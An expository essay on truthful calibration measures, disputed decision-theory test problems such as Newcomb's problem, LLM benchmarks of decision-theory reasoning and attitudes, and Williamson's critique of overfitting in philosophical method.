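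Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, solve this problem with only two groups. They pick a cutoff at random between 0 and 1 and separate the forecasts below it from the rest. They then add up the errors within each group, square the two totals, add the squares and divide by T². The measure is the average over all cutoffs. Its expected value is a penalty for the gap between the forecasts and the true probabilities, plus

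(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + ... + p_T(1 − p_T)) / T²,

where the p's are the true probabilities. The forecaster cannot change this second part, and honesty reduces the first to zero. Telling everyone the exact average risk of the group does equally well for one fixed group, but honesty is the only best policy when the people are a random sample.

Truthfulness also makes comparisons more stable. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to more than two outcomes and applies it to image classifiers. Changing the number of groups from 5 to 2,000 reversed the relationship between calibration and predictive quality under a standard calibration error, but not under the paper's truthful measures.

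When outcomes arrive one at a time, perfect truthfulness is impossible for any complete and sound measure, as Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather for ten days, and it then rains for ten days for certain. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the first ten days are all dry. An honest forecaster then has ten forecasts of 50% with no rain at all, which looks like terrible calibration. If she keeps saying 50% through the ten rainy days, her record looks perfect. With enough days, a complete and sound measure must give the second record a lower penalty, so she gains by misreporting in this rare case and loses nothing otherwise. (This version of the argument assumes that the order of the days doesn't matter, but the full proof covers measures that depend on order.)

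The gain can be tiny because such histories are so rare. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for chance from the smooth calibration error and add a small multiple of the Brier score. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is then at most 1 + δ times the lowest possible, where δ shrinks almost exponentially as the number of days grows. This nearly removes the incentive to misreport.

A tester may also want a low penalty to guarantee that people who act on the forecasts will not regret it. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show that a complete measure with this guarantee can heavily reward misreporting, because decisions change abruptly at thresholds and a strategic forecaster can exploit this. The conflict largely disappears if small random disturbances affect the true probabilities, which then rarely fall exactly on a threshold. A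 measure that again counts a random selection of days is then approximately truthful.

### Passing while withholding information

All these measures assume that the forecaster cares only about her score. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) study a forecaster who also cares what her audience does. The audience follows her forecasts as long as she passes a calibration test, and the penalty for failing is large enough that she wants to keep passing.

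In one of Jain and Perchet's examples, each day's weather is the same as the day before with probability 80%. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster can instead say 60% after two-thirds of the rainy days and a third of the dry ones, and 40% otherwise. It then rains after 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60% of her 60% forecasts, so she is calibrated, but her forecasts are less informative. She cannot exaggerate what she knows by forecasting 100% and 0%, because those forecasts would soon fail. Jain and Perchet prove that when the process is stable over time, a calibrated forecaster can blend days with different probabilities as she likes but cannot claim to know more than she does.

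Blending can benefit the forecaster. Jain and Perchet consider a financial platform that knows each day whether the market has a 5% or 95% probability of rising. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer. For some values of these two benefits, its best forecasts are 15% and 85%. It says 15% on eight-ninths of the 5% days and one-ninth of the 95% days, and 85% on the rest. An ignorant platform could also pass the test, but it couldn't choose which days to blend, so knowledge is valuable to the forecaster even when the test cannot detect it.

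Jain and Perchet show that calibrated forecasts give the audience some protection, because someone who follows them does at least as well in the long run as with any single action repeated every day. But the audience may still gain nothing from what the forecaster knows. Suppose a family cancels its picnic whenever the chance of rain is at least 70%, and the forecaster earns a commission on picnics. Honest forecasts would lead the family to cancel after every rainy day. With forecasts of 60% and 40%, the family never cancels, just as it would if it knew only that it rains on half of all days.

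## Newcomb's problem and its relatives: tests whose right answer is disputed

Theorists compare decision theories on short imaginary problems, but they often disagree about the verdict, meaning the answer that a problem requires. This makes decision theories harder to grade than calibration, where people can agree on who passed a test even if they disagree about what the test is worth.

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the player to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. As *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts, Nozick gave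 two seemingly valid arguments for opposite choices.

### Three theories of choice

Under causal, evidential and functional decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each would be if she took that action. The theories differ on what "if" means in this definition.

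Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action only by what it would cause, holding everything else fixed. The player's choice cannot change the probability p that the million is already in the box. One-boxing is therefore worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so CDT recommends two-boxing whatever p is. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe CDT as the modern academic standard.

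Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an action as evidence and recommends the action that would be the best news. One-boxing would be good news because it would mean the predictor had probably filled the box. Its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. An agent who follows EDT takes one box, and would do so with any predictor who was right more than 50.05% of the time.

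Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one displays 7,336 as the answer to 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate predictor has in effect worked out the output of the player's decision function. An agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if that function had a different output, so she imagines the prediction changing along with her choice. Her calculation again gives $990,000 and $11,000, and she takes one box. But logic determines a function's output, so she has to imagine something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this.

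### Three related problems

The smoking lesion problem imagines a world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the disease. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the expected values under EDT are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. An EDT agent therefore refrains, although this does nothing to protect her. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because neither the action nor the decision function affects whether they get cancer.

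In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. The hitchhiker values survival at $1,000,000. Once in the city, the hitchhiker has nothing to gain by paying, so one who follows CDT or EDT would refuse. That hitchhiker can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave them behind. A hitchhiker who follows FDT pays. Before the driver decides, the expected loss is $10,990 for someone who would pay and $990,000 for someone who wouldn't.

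XOR blackmail comes from Soares and Fallenstein. ("XOR" is the logical term for "exactly one of the two".) An automated stock trader thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly whether the trader would pay $100 million on request. The researcher then sends a letter asking for the money if exactly one of these is true:

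- There is no scandal, and the trader will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the trader will not pay.

The letter explains all this. Once a trader has received it, paying would prove there is no scandal and refusing would prove there is one. A trader that follows EDT prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it pays. One that follows CDT or FDT refuses, because paying can't prevent a scandal. A trader disposed to pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. A trader disposed to refuse has an expected loss of $0.6 million.

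| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Don't pay | Pay | Don't pay |

### What counts as a pass

Causal decision theorists count one-boxing in Newcomb's problem as a failure, while evidential and functional decision theorists count it as a pass. By contrast, everyone who accepts the conjecture behind the Benford test agrees that the correct probability is log₁₀(2), or about 30%.

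This dispute affects how much an evaluator can learn from a candidate's answer. Suppose good reasoners always give the right answer and bad ones choose at random between one box and two. If an evaluator thinks one-boxing is right with probability q, seeing a candidate take one box multiplies the evaluator's odds that the candidate is a good reasoner by 2q. The odds double for an evaluator who is certain that one-boxing is right, rise by a factor of 1.4 for one who is 70% sure, and don't change for one who is undecided. A convinced two-boxer takes the same answer as proof that the candidate is not a good reasoner.

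More problems of the same kind don't necessarily help. In the problem called Death in Damascus, Death will come for a man tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and has already predicted perfectly which city the man will choose. If the man bought a truly random coin for $1 and tossed it to choose his city, he would have a 50% chance of survival, which he values at $500,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a man who follows CDT will not buy the coin. He treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he calculates that he has at least a 50% chance of survival without it. They call this "wildly irrational".

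The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of their paper for a journal, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT gets cases like this wrong. He knows of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic answer, and he suspects that Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, would say the same about EDT. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares present FDT as a solution to the counterexamples to CDT and EDT, but this is an advantage only for readers who accept that the cases are counterexamples.

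Intuitions also vary between problems with the same structure. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box if she expects the player to leave the $1,000 in the other after seeing both full. A player who sees the million is in the same position as the hitchhiker in the city. Each has already received something worth $1,000,000, probably because someone predicted that they would now give up $1,000. Some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this may be because dying in the desert is more vivid or because cheating a rescuer seems immoral. They find it hard to trust intuitions that depend so much on how the story is told.

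### Details that change the verdict

Even the table's entries depend on details that the problems often leave out. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that the smoker can notice her own craving. Once she has, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT lets her smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this "tickle defense" works here, and they add another reason to distrust the problem. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The agent must therefore live among people who decide differently from her, without knowing that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

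XOR blackmail is a better test of EDT because the tickle defense doesn't apply. A trader that follows EDT pays even if it knows everything about its own motives.

FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill imagines that Scottish people tend to one-box, English people tend to two-box, and the predictor looks only at nationality. She doesn't compute anything like the player's decision function. MacAskill argues that FDT would most naturally treat the connection as a mere correlation and recommend two boxes, although the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Abram Demski, defending FDT in the comments, replies that it isn't clear one should take one box against such a crude predictor. Demski may be right, but then knowing that a predictor is right 99% of the time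 isn't enough to determine what FDT recommends.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers win more money. If 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers play, about 99 of the one-boxers find a million dollars, but only about one of the two-boxers does. The one-boxers win $990,000 on average and the two-boxers win $11,000. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the question a one-boxer might ask a two-boxer who claims to be more rational.

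Causal decision theorists usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. A typical two-boxer faces an opaque box that is already empty, so she does the best she can by taking both boxes, since taking only the opaque one would leave her with nothing. The opaque box is full for a typical one-boxer, who gives up an extra $1,000 by not taking both.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad theory. In their example, an agent who always picks the action that comes first in the alphabet would do very well if a predictor paid people for following that rule, but nobody would adopt the rule on this evidence. They say the comparison with Newcomb's problem fails because there are other reasons to think alphabetical order is a bad guide to action. Whether one-boxing is irrational is the question at issue, so a causal decision theorist cannot dismiss one-boxers' larger winnings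 by assuming that it is.

The version with transparent boxes shows why both sides can claim to do better. The average winnings with a 99% accurate predictor are as follows.

| Players compared | Follow CDT | Follow FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who plays | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Those who see a full box | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Those who see an empty box | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Among players who see the same thing, those who follow CDT always do at least as well as those who follow FDT. FDT's followers still win far more overall, because 99% of them see a full box, compared with 1% of CDT's followers. Schwarz uses cases like this to argue that success depends on how one measures it. Schwarz prefers to compare people facing the same decision problem, no matter how they got into it, and by that measure CDT's followers generally do better, but he admits he has no proof that this measure is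 the better one. Comparing winnings therefore can't settle which theory is better unless people first agree on whom to compare.

Another test, proposed by Soares and Fallenstein, is whether a theory recommends its own continued use. Suppose a program that follows CDT is about to be copied and will then play a game against its copy. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, but whatever the other does, a player earns 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the program rewrite itself to cooperate, because the change would cause the copy to cooperate too. Once the copy exists, CDT recommends defecting and leaving the code alone. So a program that follows CDT would choose to stop following it, but only if it can rewrite itself before it is copied.

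Some causal decision theorists accept this result and see nothing irrational in it. MacAskill explains their position by comparison with chess, where the goal is checkmate but a player does better by following rules of thumb about openings than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, causal decision theorists can hold that defecting is the right act and that a cooperator is the right sort of agent to be. This is consistent, but it means that the best agent will sometimes do the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of rational choice should not have that consequence, so the two sides also disagree about whether self-endorsement is a necessary condition.

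### Fair problems

The choice of test problems can determine which decision theory wins. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) describes a hypothetical government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, so that adopting the theory would clearly make people worse off. A reply to the post points out that the same trick works against any theory, because one can always imagine a powerful being who rewards everyone except the theory's followers. The proof that every policy is Pareto optimal works in a similar way.

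Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that problem. The version that Schwarz refereed said "actual and counterfactual behavior", which is clearer. A hitchhiker whom the driver leaves in the desert never gets the chance to pay, so her outcome depends on what she would have done. Payoffs in a fair problem can depend on what agents do or would do, but not on how they decide.

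By this standard, Newcomb's problem is fair. The predictor fills the opaque box for anyone she expects to take only that box, whatever their reasons. If she scanned a player's brain and left the box empty because the player followed CDT, the problem would be unfair, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they would not count the result against CDT. They had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

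A fair test requires the agent to have accurate beliefs, so the smoking lesion problem is not a fair test of EDT, even though philosophers have long used it as one. The correlation between smoking and cancer comes from people who don't decide as an EDT agent does, so it is misleading evidence for her.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention a more serious difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone has a copy of an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The payoffs depend only on behavior, so the problem meets their definition, taken literally. Yet the FDT agent always loses, while others may win. (The same kind of construction defeats every deterministic forecaster.) Intuitively, one should compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of a CDT agent. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to find the corresponding problem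 for another theory in general, so they have no general rule for excluding this one.

### Objections to the restriction

Schwarz objects that "depends on" is ambiguous. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often beat FDT. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the player can't control. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, but considers that reading tailored to FDT.

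In Schwarz's Procreation example, following FDT also seems to make people worse off. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he prefers a miserable life to never having existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them. A man who follows CDT doesn't have children and is better off as a result.

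A commenter answered that the story would be inconsistent if father and son were certain to choose alike, and that if they were only likely to, following FDT would make the son more likely to exist. Schwarz replied that the case was meant to be uncertain, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in it. The disagreement is again about whom to compare. Among people who exist, those who follow CDT are happier. FDT looks better only if the comparison includes people who might never have been born, and counting them is much stranger than counting players who find an empty box.

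MacAskill objects that nobody has defined the class of fair problems or explained why it matters, so doing best in that class is a weak argument for FDT. He adds that saying FDT gets more utility in the classic problems begs the question, because the theories disagree about how to calculate expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares also ask which theory one would want one's daughter to follow. MacAskill answers that it depends on the world she will live in. In a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake, any other theory would be better for her.

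MacAskill proposes a different kind of necessary condition, called Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain what each option will bring to choose the best one. FDT fails this test in a problem called Bomb. There are two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn to death anyone who takes it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right one. If she had expected the agent to take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in either. The agent can see the bomb and will never face another predictor. An agent who follows CDT or EDT would pay the $100, but one who follows FDT would take the box with the bomb.

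### Judging plans in advance

Demski's reply to MacAskill is the most developed defense. Demski concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares should have given a setting in which "fair" has a rigorous definition, and proposes a standard that doesn't need the word. Under this standard, a decision problem should specify precisely how agents are put into it. We then judge an agent's whole policy by its expected utility, using the probabilities the problem assigns before the agent observes anything.

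In Bomb, an agent whose policy is to go left burns to death with probability 10^−24. An agent whose policy is to go right almost certainly pays $100. Going left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^26. Demski compares an agent who regrets this policy on seeing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational.

MacAskill had anticipated this standard and objected that it ignores what people learn. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Judged by her original beliefs, avocado is still the better choice. Demski answers that the policy with the highest expected utility is "choose whichever I turn out to like", so she should have the hummus. Policies can depend on evidence, and in most problems the best policy is to choose the best option given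 the evidence. The best policy differs from this only when someone's prediction of the agent's response affects what she observes, as in Bomb.

This answers the complaint about vagueness, at least for problems with one player and no logical uncertainty, but not the objection from Guaranteed Payoffs. Demski explains why someone should want to be disposed to go left, while MacAskill asks what a person should do when they can see the bomb and no future prediction depends on their choice. A causal decision theorist can accept everything Demski says about dispositions and still pay the $100. Demski's standard is therefore a good test of decision theories only for someone who thinks agents should follow the policy that was best in advance.

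### Separating knowledge from opinion

Even when people disagree about whether to take one box, one can still test whether a candidate understands the arguments. For example, the question "What does CDT recommend in Newcomb's problem?" has a correct answer whichever theory is true. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors used this principle to build a set of questions for language models. Its capability questions have answers that experts agree on, whatever theory they favor, while its attitude questions ask which theory or action the model prefers.

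The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) recounts that the models that did best on the capability questions were more likely to favor one-boxing, as were those that scored higher on general tests of ability. That post put Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion to models from early 2026 and found that they take one box and smoke. (A "thirder" answers one-third to an unrelated probability puzzle.) Of the three theories in the table, only FDT recommends both actions. But both problems are famous, and a model may have read the standard answers many times, so the result is weak evidence of how it would reason about an unfamiliar problem.

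The current version of the question set, DTBench, is a better test in this respect because most of its questions are original. It has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A second expert independently checked every answer. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions, so a model that reliably answered half of them correctly and guessed the rest would score about 70%. Epoch AI leaves the attitude questions out of the score because they have no objectively correct answers. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, from Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, also uses only the capability questions. The index combines three tests of reasoning about matters that experiments and proofs can't easily settle.

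The link between capability and attitude has persisted. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding, in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that greater capability went with attitudes more favorable to EDT. Agreement among the models that best understand the arguments would be fairly strong evidence for one-boxing if they had reached it independently, but they learn from overlapping collections of text, which include many arguments for one-boxing.

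The attitude questions can also measure something other than attitudes. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1: The Model Card* (2026) describes a question in which an AI assistant notices that a program will train another AI to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could also think no warning is necessary.

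Models can also be tested on what they do in Newcomb-like situations, not just on what they say about them. Kundu and colleagues had models play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar its opponent was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, as EDT would suggest. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, as CDT recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its games, but stopped cooperating altogether as similarity rose further, which fits neither theory.

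*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) shows that training can change a model's attitudes without giving it any argument about which theory is right. The model, Kimi K2.6, played against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. For each game, the experimenters collected 16 of the model's answers, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

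Suppose 12 of the 16 answers are to cooperate. A cooperator averages about 0.47 points and a defector 1.6, so the training encourages defection. Yet each answer would get 1 point if all 16 cooperated and nothing if all 16 defected. The scoring compares answers within a group while holding the others fixed, just as a causal decision theorist compares players who face the same boxes.

After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that CDT is the correct theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. One of these questions mentions a 2013 survey of users of the internet forum LessWrong, in which one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing, and asks the model to take this into account when choosing between the theories. On this question, Kimi chose CDT about 12% of the time before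 training and 25% afterward.

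## Philosophical theories fitted to counterexamples

In 1963, Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, but nearly all of them accepted Gettier's verdict on these cases. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith has no idea where Brown is, but picks a city at random and infers "Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona". In fact, Jones is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet he doesn't seem to know it.

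In what philosophers call the method of cases, one philosopher proposes necessary and sufficient conditions for something such as knowledge. Another imagines a case where the conditions give the wrong answer, and the first adds a clause to deal with it. Agreement with clear cases is thus a necessary-condition test for theories.

### Three repairs to the definition of knowledge

Michael Clark suggested in 1963 that a person who knows something must not have relied on any false belief. This condition excludes Smith's case, because Smith relied on the false belief that Jones owns a Ford. In 1974, Richard Feldman described a more cautious Smith, who knows that someone in his office drives a Ford and has shown him ownership papers. From this he infers that someone in the office owns a Ford. The person with the papers is a fraud, but another colleague does own one. Everything Smith relied on is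 true, but he still doesn't seem to know that someone in the office owns a Ford.

Alvin Goldman proposed in 1967 that a belief is knowledge only if the fact itself causes it in a suitable way. This deals with the cautious Smith, because the second colleague's Ford played no part in causing his belief. Goldman later published a problem case for this proposal, which he credited to Carl Ginet. Henry drives through a district full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. The barn causes his belief in the normal way, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, since a fake would have fooled him.

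Robert Nozick's 1981 definition of knowledge requires, among other things, that the person would not have believed the claim if it were false. Henry fails this condition. Saul Kripke replied with a version in which the real barn is red and none of the fakes could be red. If there were no red barn in front of him, Henry would not believe that there was one. By Nozick's definition, Henry therefore knows that he is looking at a red barn but doesn't know that he is looking at a barn.

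In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), Timothy Williamson argues that philosophers should have found this pattern alarming. In a draft of the book's second chapter, *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), he compares it to the way Ptolemaic astronomers added another small circle to a planet's path whenever an observation didn't fit.

### Five points and a line

Suppose y is always equal to x. Someone measures y at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 but misrecords the middle value as 4, so the data are 0, 1, 4, 3 and 4. A polynomial with five adjustable coefficients can pass through all five points:

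y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)/2.

The best straight line, with the smallest total squared error, is y = x + 0.4.

| | Adjustable coefficients | Misses on the five points | Prediction at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 5 | None | 25 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0.4 on four points, 1.6 on the middle one | 5.4 |
| Truth | | 2 on the middle point | 5 |

The curve fits the data perfectly but predicts badly. The line also shows where to look for the mistake, because it misses the middle point by four times as much as any other. Someone who uses the curve has no reason to check that measurement, because the curve passes exactly through it.

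New data don't solve the problem if the theorist keeps adding coefficients. The curve predicts 96 at x = 6, where the true value is 6. After a correct measurement at x = 5, a new curve through all six points predicts −24. The best-fitting straight line through the six points predicts about 6.1.

In Williamson's analogy, the measurements stand for verdicts on cases and the coefficients stand for a theory's clauses. Scientists call such adjustable parts degrees of freedom. If a theorist can add a clause to accommodate any verdict, no verdict will look suspicious. In *Book Discussion* (Williamson, Berčić and colleagues, 2025), Williamson points out that scientists reject some theories for needless complexity before any data count against them. For example, nobody would consider the theory that general relativity is true everywhere except in Oxford on Christmas Day 1983.

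Williamson accepts Gettier's verdict, and the analogy doesn't imply that it was the misrecorded point. He conjectures that accepting it didn't lead philosophers to reject a correct definition of knowledge, because there is no correct definition of the kind they were looking for. The verdict on the fake-barn case is a better candidate for an error. David Colaço and colleagues reported in 2014 that members of the general public tended to say that people in Henry's position do know. If the public is right, the case is not a counterexample to Goldman's theory, and anyone who designed a definition to exclude Henry fitted it to a mistake.

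### How one wrong verdict can sink a true theory

Williamson borrows the term "error-fragile" from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg for a method in which a single mistake can have catastrophic effects. Suppose there are 60 standard cases about knowledge, and the accepted verdict on each has an independent 95% chance of being right. A true theory will agree with all 60 verdicts only about 5% of the time. If philosophers reject any theory that conflicts with a verdict, they will almost certainly reject the true one. If they tolerated up to eight conflicts, they would keep it more than 99% of the time, but would also keep false theories that go wrong in only a few cases.

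This arithmetic is too optimistic if people share the same errors. Williamson argues that many verdicts come from heuristics, quick mental rules that are reliable enough to be useful but sometimes fail. One such rule is that small changes don't matter. A man with no hair is bald, and one extra hair never seems to make a bald man not bald. Applying this rule 100,000 times leads to the conclusion that a man with a full head of hair is bald. At least one step must be wrong, but each seems obviously right, so asking more people would not reveal which.

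Williamson believes there is an exact number of hairs at which baldness ends, though nobody can know what it is. In a 2025 review of the book, Daniel Greco calls him "a paradigmatic bullet biter", meaning someone who accepts strange consequences to keep a simple theory.

When a verdict conflicts with a theory, a philosopher can leave the conflict unresolved instead of abandoning the theory or adding a clause to it. Williamson recommends this approach, which the historian Thomas Kuhn described in science. Researchers treat some conflicts as anomalies and carry on until they find the explanation or a rival theory accounts for both the anomalies and everything else.

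### When is it fair to reject a verdict?

Anyone can blame an inconvenient verdict on a faulty heuristic. Williamson therefore sets four demands for someone who wants to keep the justified-true-belief theory and dismiss Gettier's verdict:

1. Say which heuristic is at fault.
2. Give independent evidence that people use it.
3. Show how it produces the verdict.
4. Explain why "know" nevertheless refers to justified true belief, and not to something that fits people's use of the word better.

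Williamson knows of no promising attempt to meet any of them. He also objects to the theory on grounds that don't depend on Gettier's verdict. For example, we explain what animals and small children do by what they know, but asking whether their beliefs are justified seems out of place.

Another objection comes from simple formal models. Suppose that anyone with a justified belief in a claim also has a justified belief in "that claim or any other". Then, on the theory, a person knows a claim exactly when it is equivalent to "A or B", where A is true and the person has a justified belief in B. "Brown is in Barcelona or Jones owns a Ford" has this form, so Gettier's case is typical of what the theory allows. The theory therefore makes knowledge an artificial mixture of a truth and a justified belief that may be unrelated.

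Williamson's own theory of "if" is a harder test of his standards. He holds that "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. After a roll of a fair die, the natural probability to give the claim "if it landed on an even number, it landed on a six" is 1/3. On Williamson's theory, the claim is true unless the die landed on a 2 or a 4, so its probability is 2/3.

Williamson explains the natural answer by a heuristic of supposing A and then judging B. His explanation does well on the first three demands, since the heuristic is simple, is plainly useful in planning, and gives exactly 1/3 here. He also argues that the heuristic sometimes leads to contradictions, in which case no theory can agree with all its results. But this shows only that some verdicts about "if" are wrong, not that the wrong ones are those that conflict with his theory.

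A reader who commented on Brian Leiter's blog post *Williamson "the bullet-biter"* (2025) raises a related objection. Competent speakers can often recognize a slip of the tongue, whereas Williamson treats a stable pattern of use as a mistake. The commenter thinks a theory of meaning should explain such patterns. This objection is strong for words like "if", because a word's meaning depends at least partly on how people use it. It is weaker in the rest of philosophy, as the commenter allows. For example, what people say about the cause of an event doesn't determine what caused it.

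Another commenter there praises Greco's review for pointing out a tension with Williamson's earlier work. Williamson had argued that a person's evidence is whatever that person knows, so a false verdict is never evidence. He now asks how theories should fit "data", some of which are false. The two views are consistent, since data in this sense are only apparent evidence. But someone who knows that Smith lacks knowledge has no reason to give up that fact for a simpler theory, so disputes over a verdict are often about whether anyone knows it is true.

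### Which parts of a theory are adjustable?

In a companion essay, *Biting Bullets*, Greco defends simple theories with an example about logical omniscience. The usual model represents an agent's beliefs by a set of possibilities. If the agent learns that a fair die landed on a prime number, only 2, 3 and 5 remain, each with probability 1/3, and the probability of a 4 falls from 1/6 to 0. A model of someone who is unsure which numbers are prime can use 12 possibilities, with each number prime in one and not prime in another. The probability of a 4 after the news can then be almost anything, because it depends on weights the modeler chooses. Greco would keep the simpler model, even though people make logical mistakes.

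Logical induction partly avoids this dilemma because it constrains the beliefs of a reasoner who is not logically omniscient, but only in the long run.

Williamson's main example of overfitting is hyperintensional theories, which distinguish between claims that are true in exactly the same possible worlds, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes". In one such theory, Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics, each sentence has a set of states that make it true and a separate set that make it false. Williamson objects that the second set is an unnecessary degree of freedom. If a language teacher explains exactly what would make a sentence true, the student can't complain of having learned only half its meaning.

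Fine (2026), in *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'*, accepts that this is a problem for the simplest sentences. His solution uses a relation of exclusion between states. For example, a patch's being red excludes its being green, and so makes "this patch is green" false. Given this relation, what makes a simple sentence true determines what makes it false. Fine regards exclusion as a constant, like the speed of light, which nobody can adjust to fit the data. He adds that Williamson's preferred theory also needs a constant, the set of all possible worlds.

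Williamson (2026) replies in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* that people who don't know a constant's value can still adjust their hypotheses about it. For example, a physicist could keep postulating extra dimensions of space, curled up too small to notice, to explain each awkward result.

Both points are right, and they suggest that counting parameters won't settle the matter. Williamson himself calls the count a rough guide, since a wave with three parameters can fit the same data as a simple cubic curve with four. It matters more whether theorists fix the exclusion relation once or revise it for each new problem case.

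### Held-out tests for philosophers

Greco mentions that statisticians guard against overfitting by testing a model on data they did not use to build it. In the five-point example, one could hold back the last measurement, which is 4. A curve through the other four points predicts −8 there, while the best straight line predicts 5.

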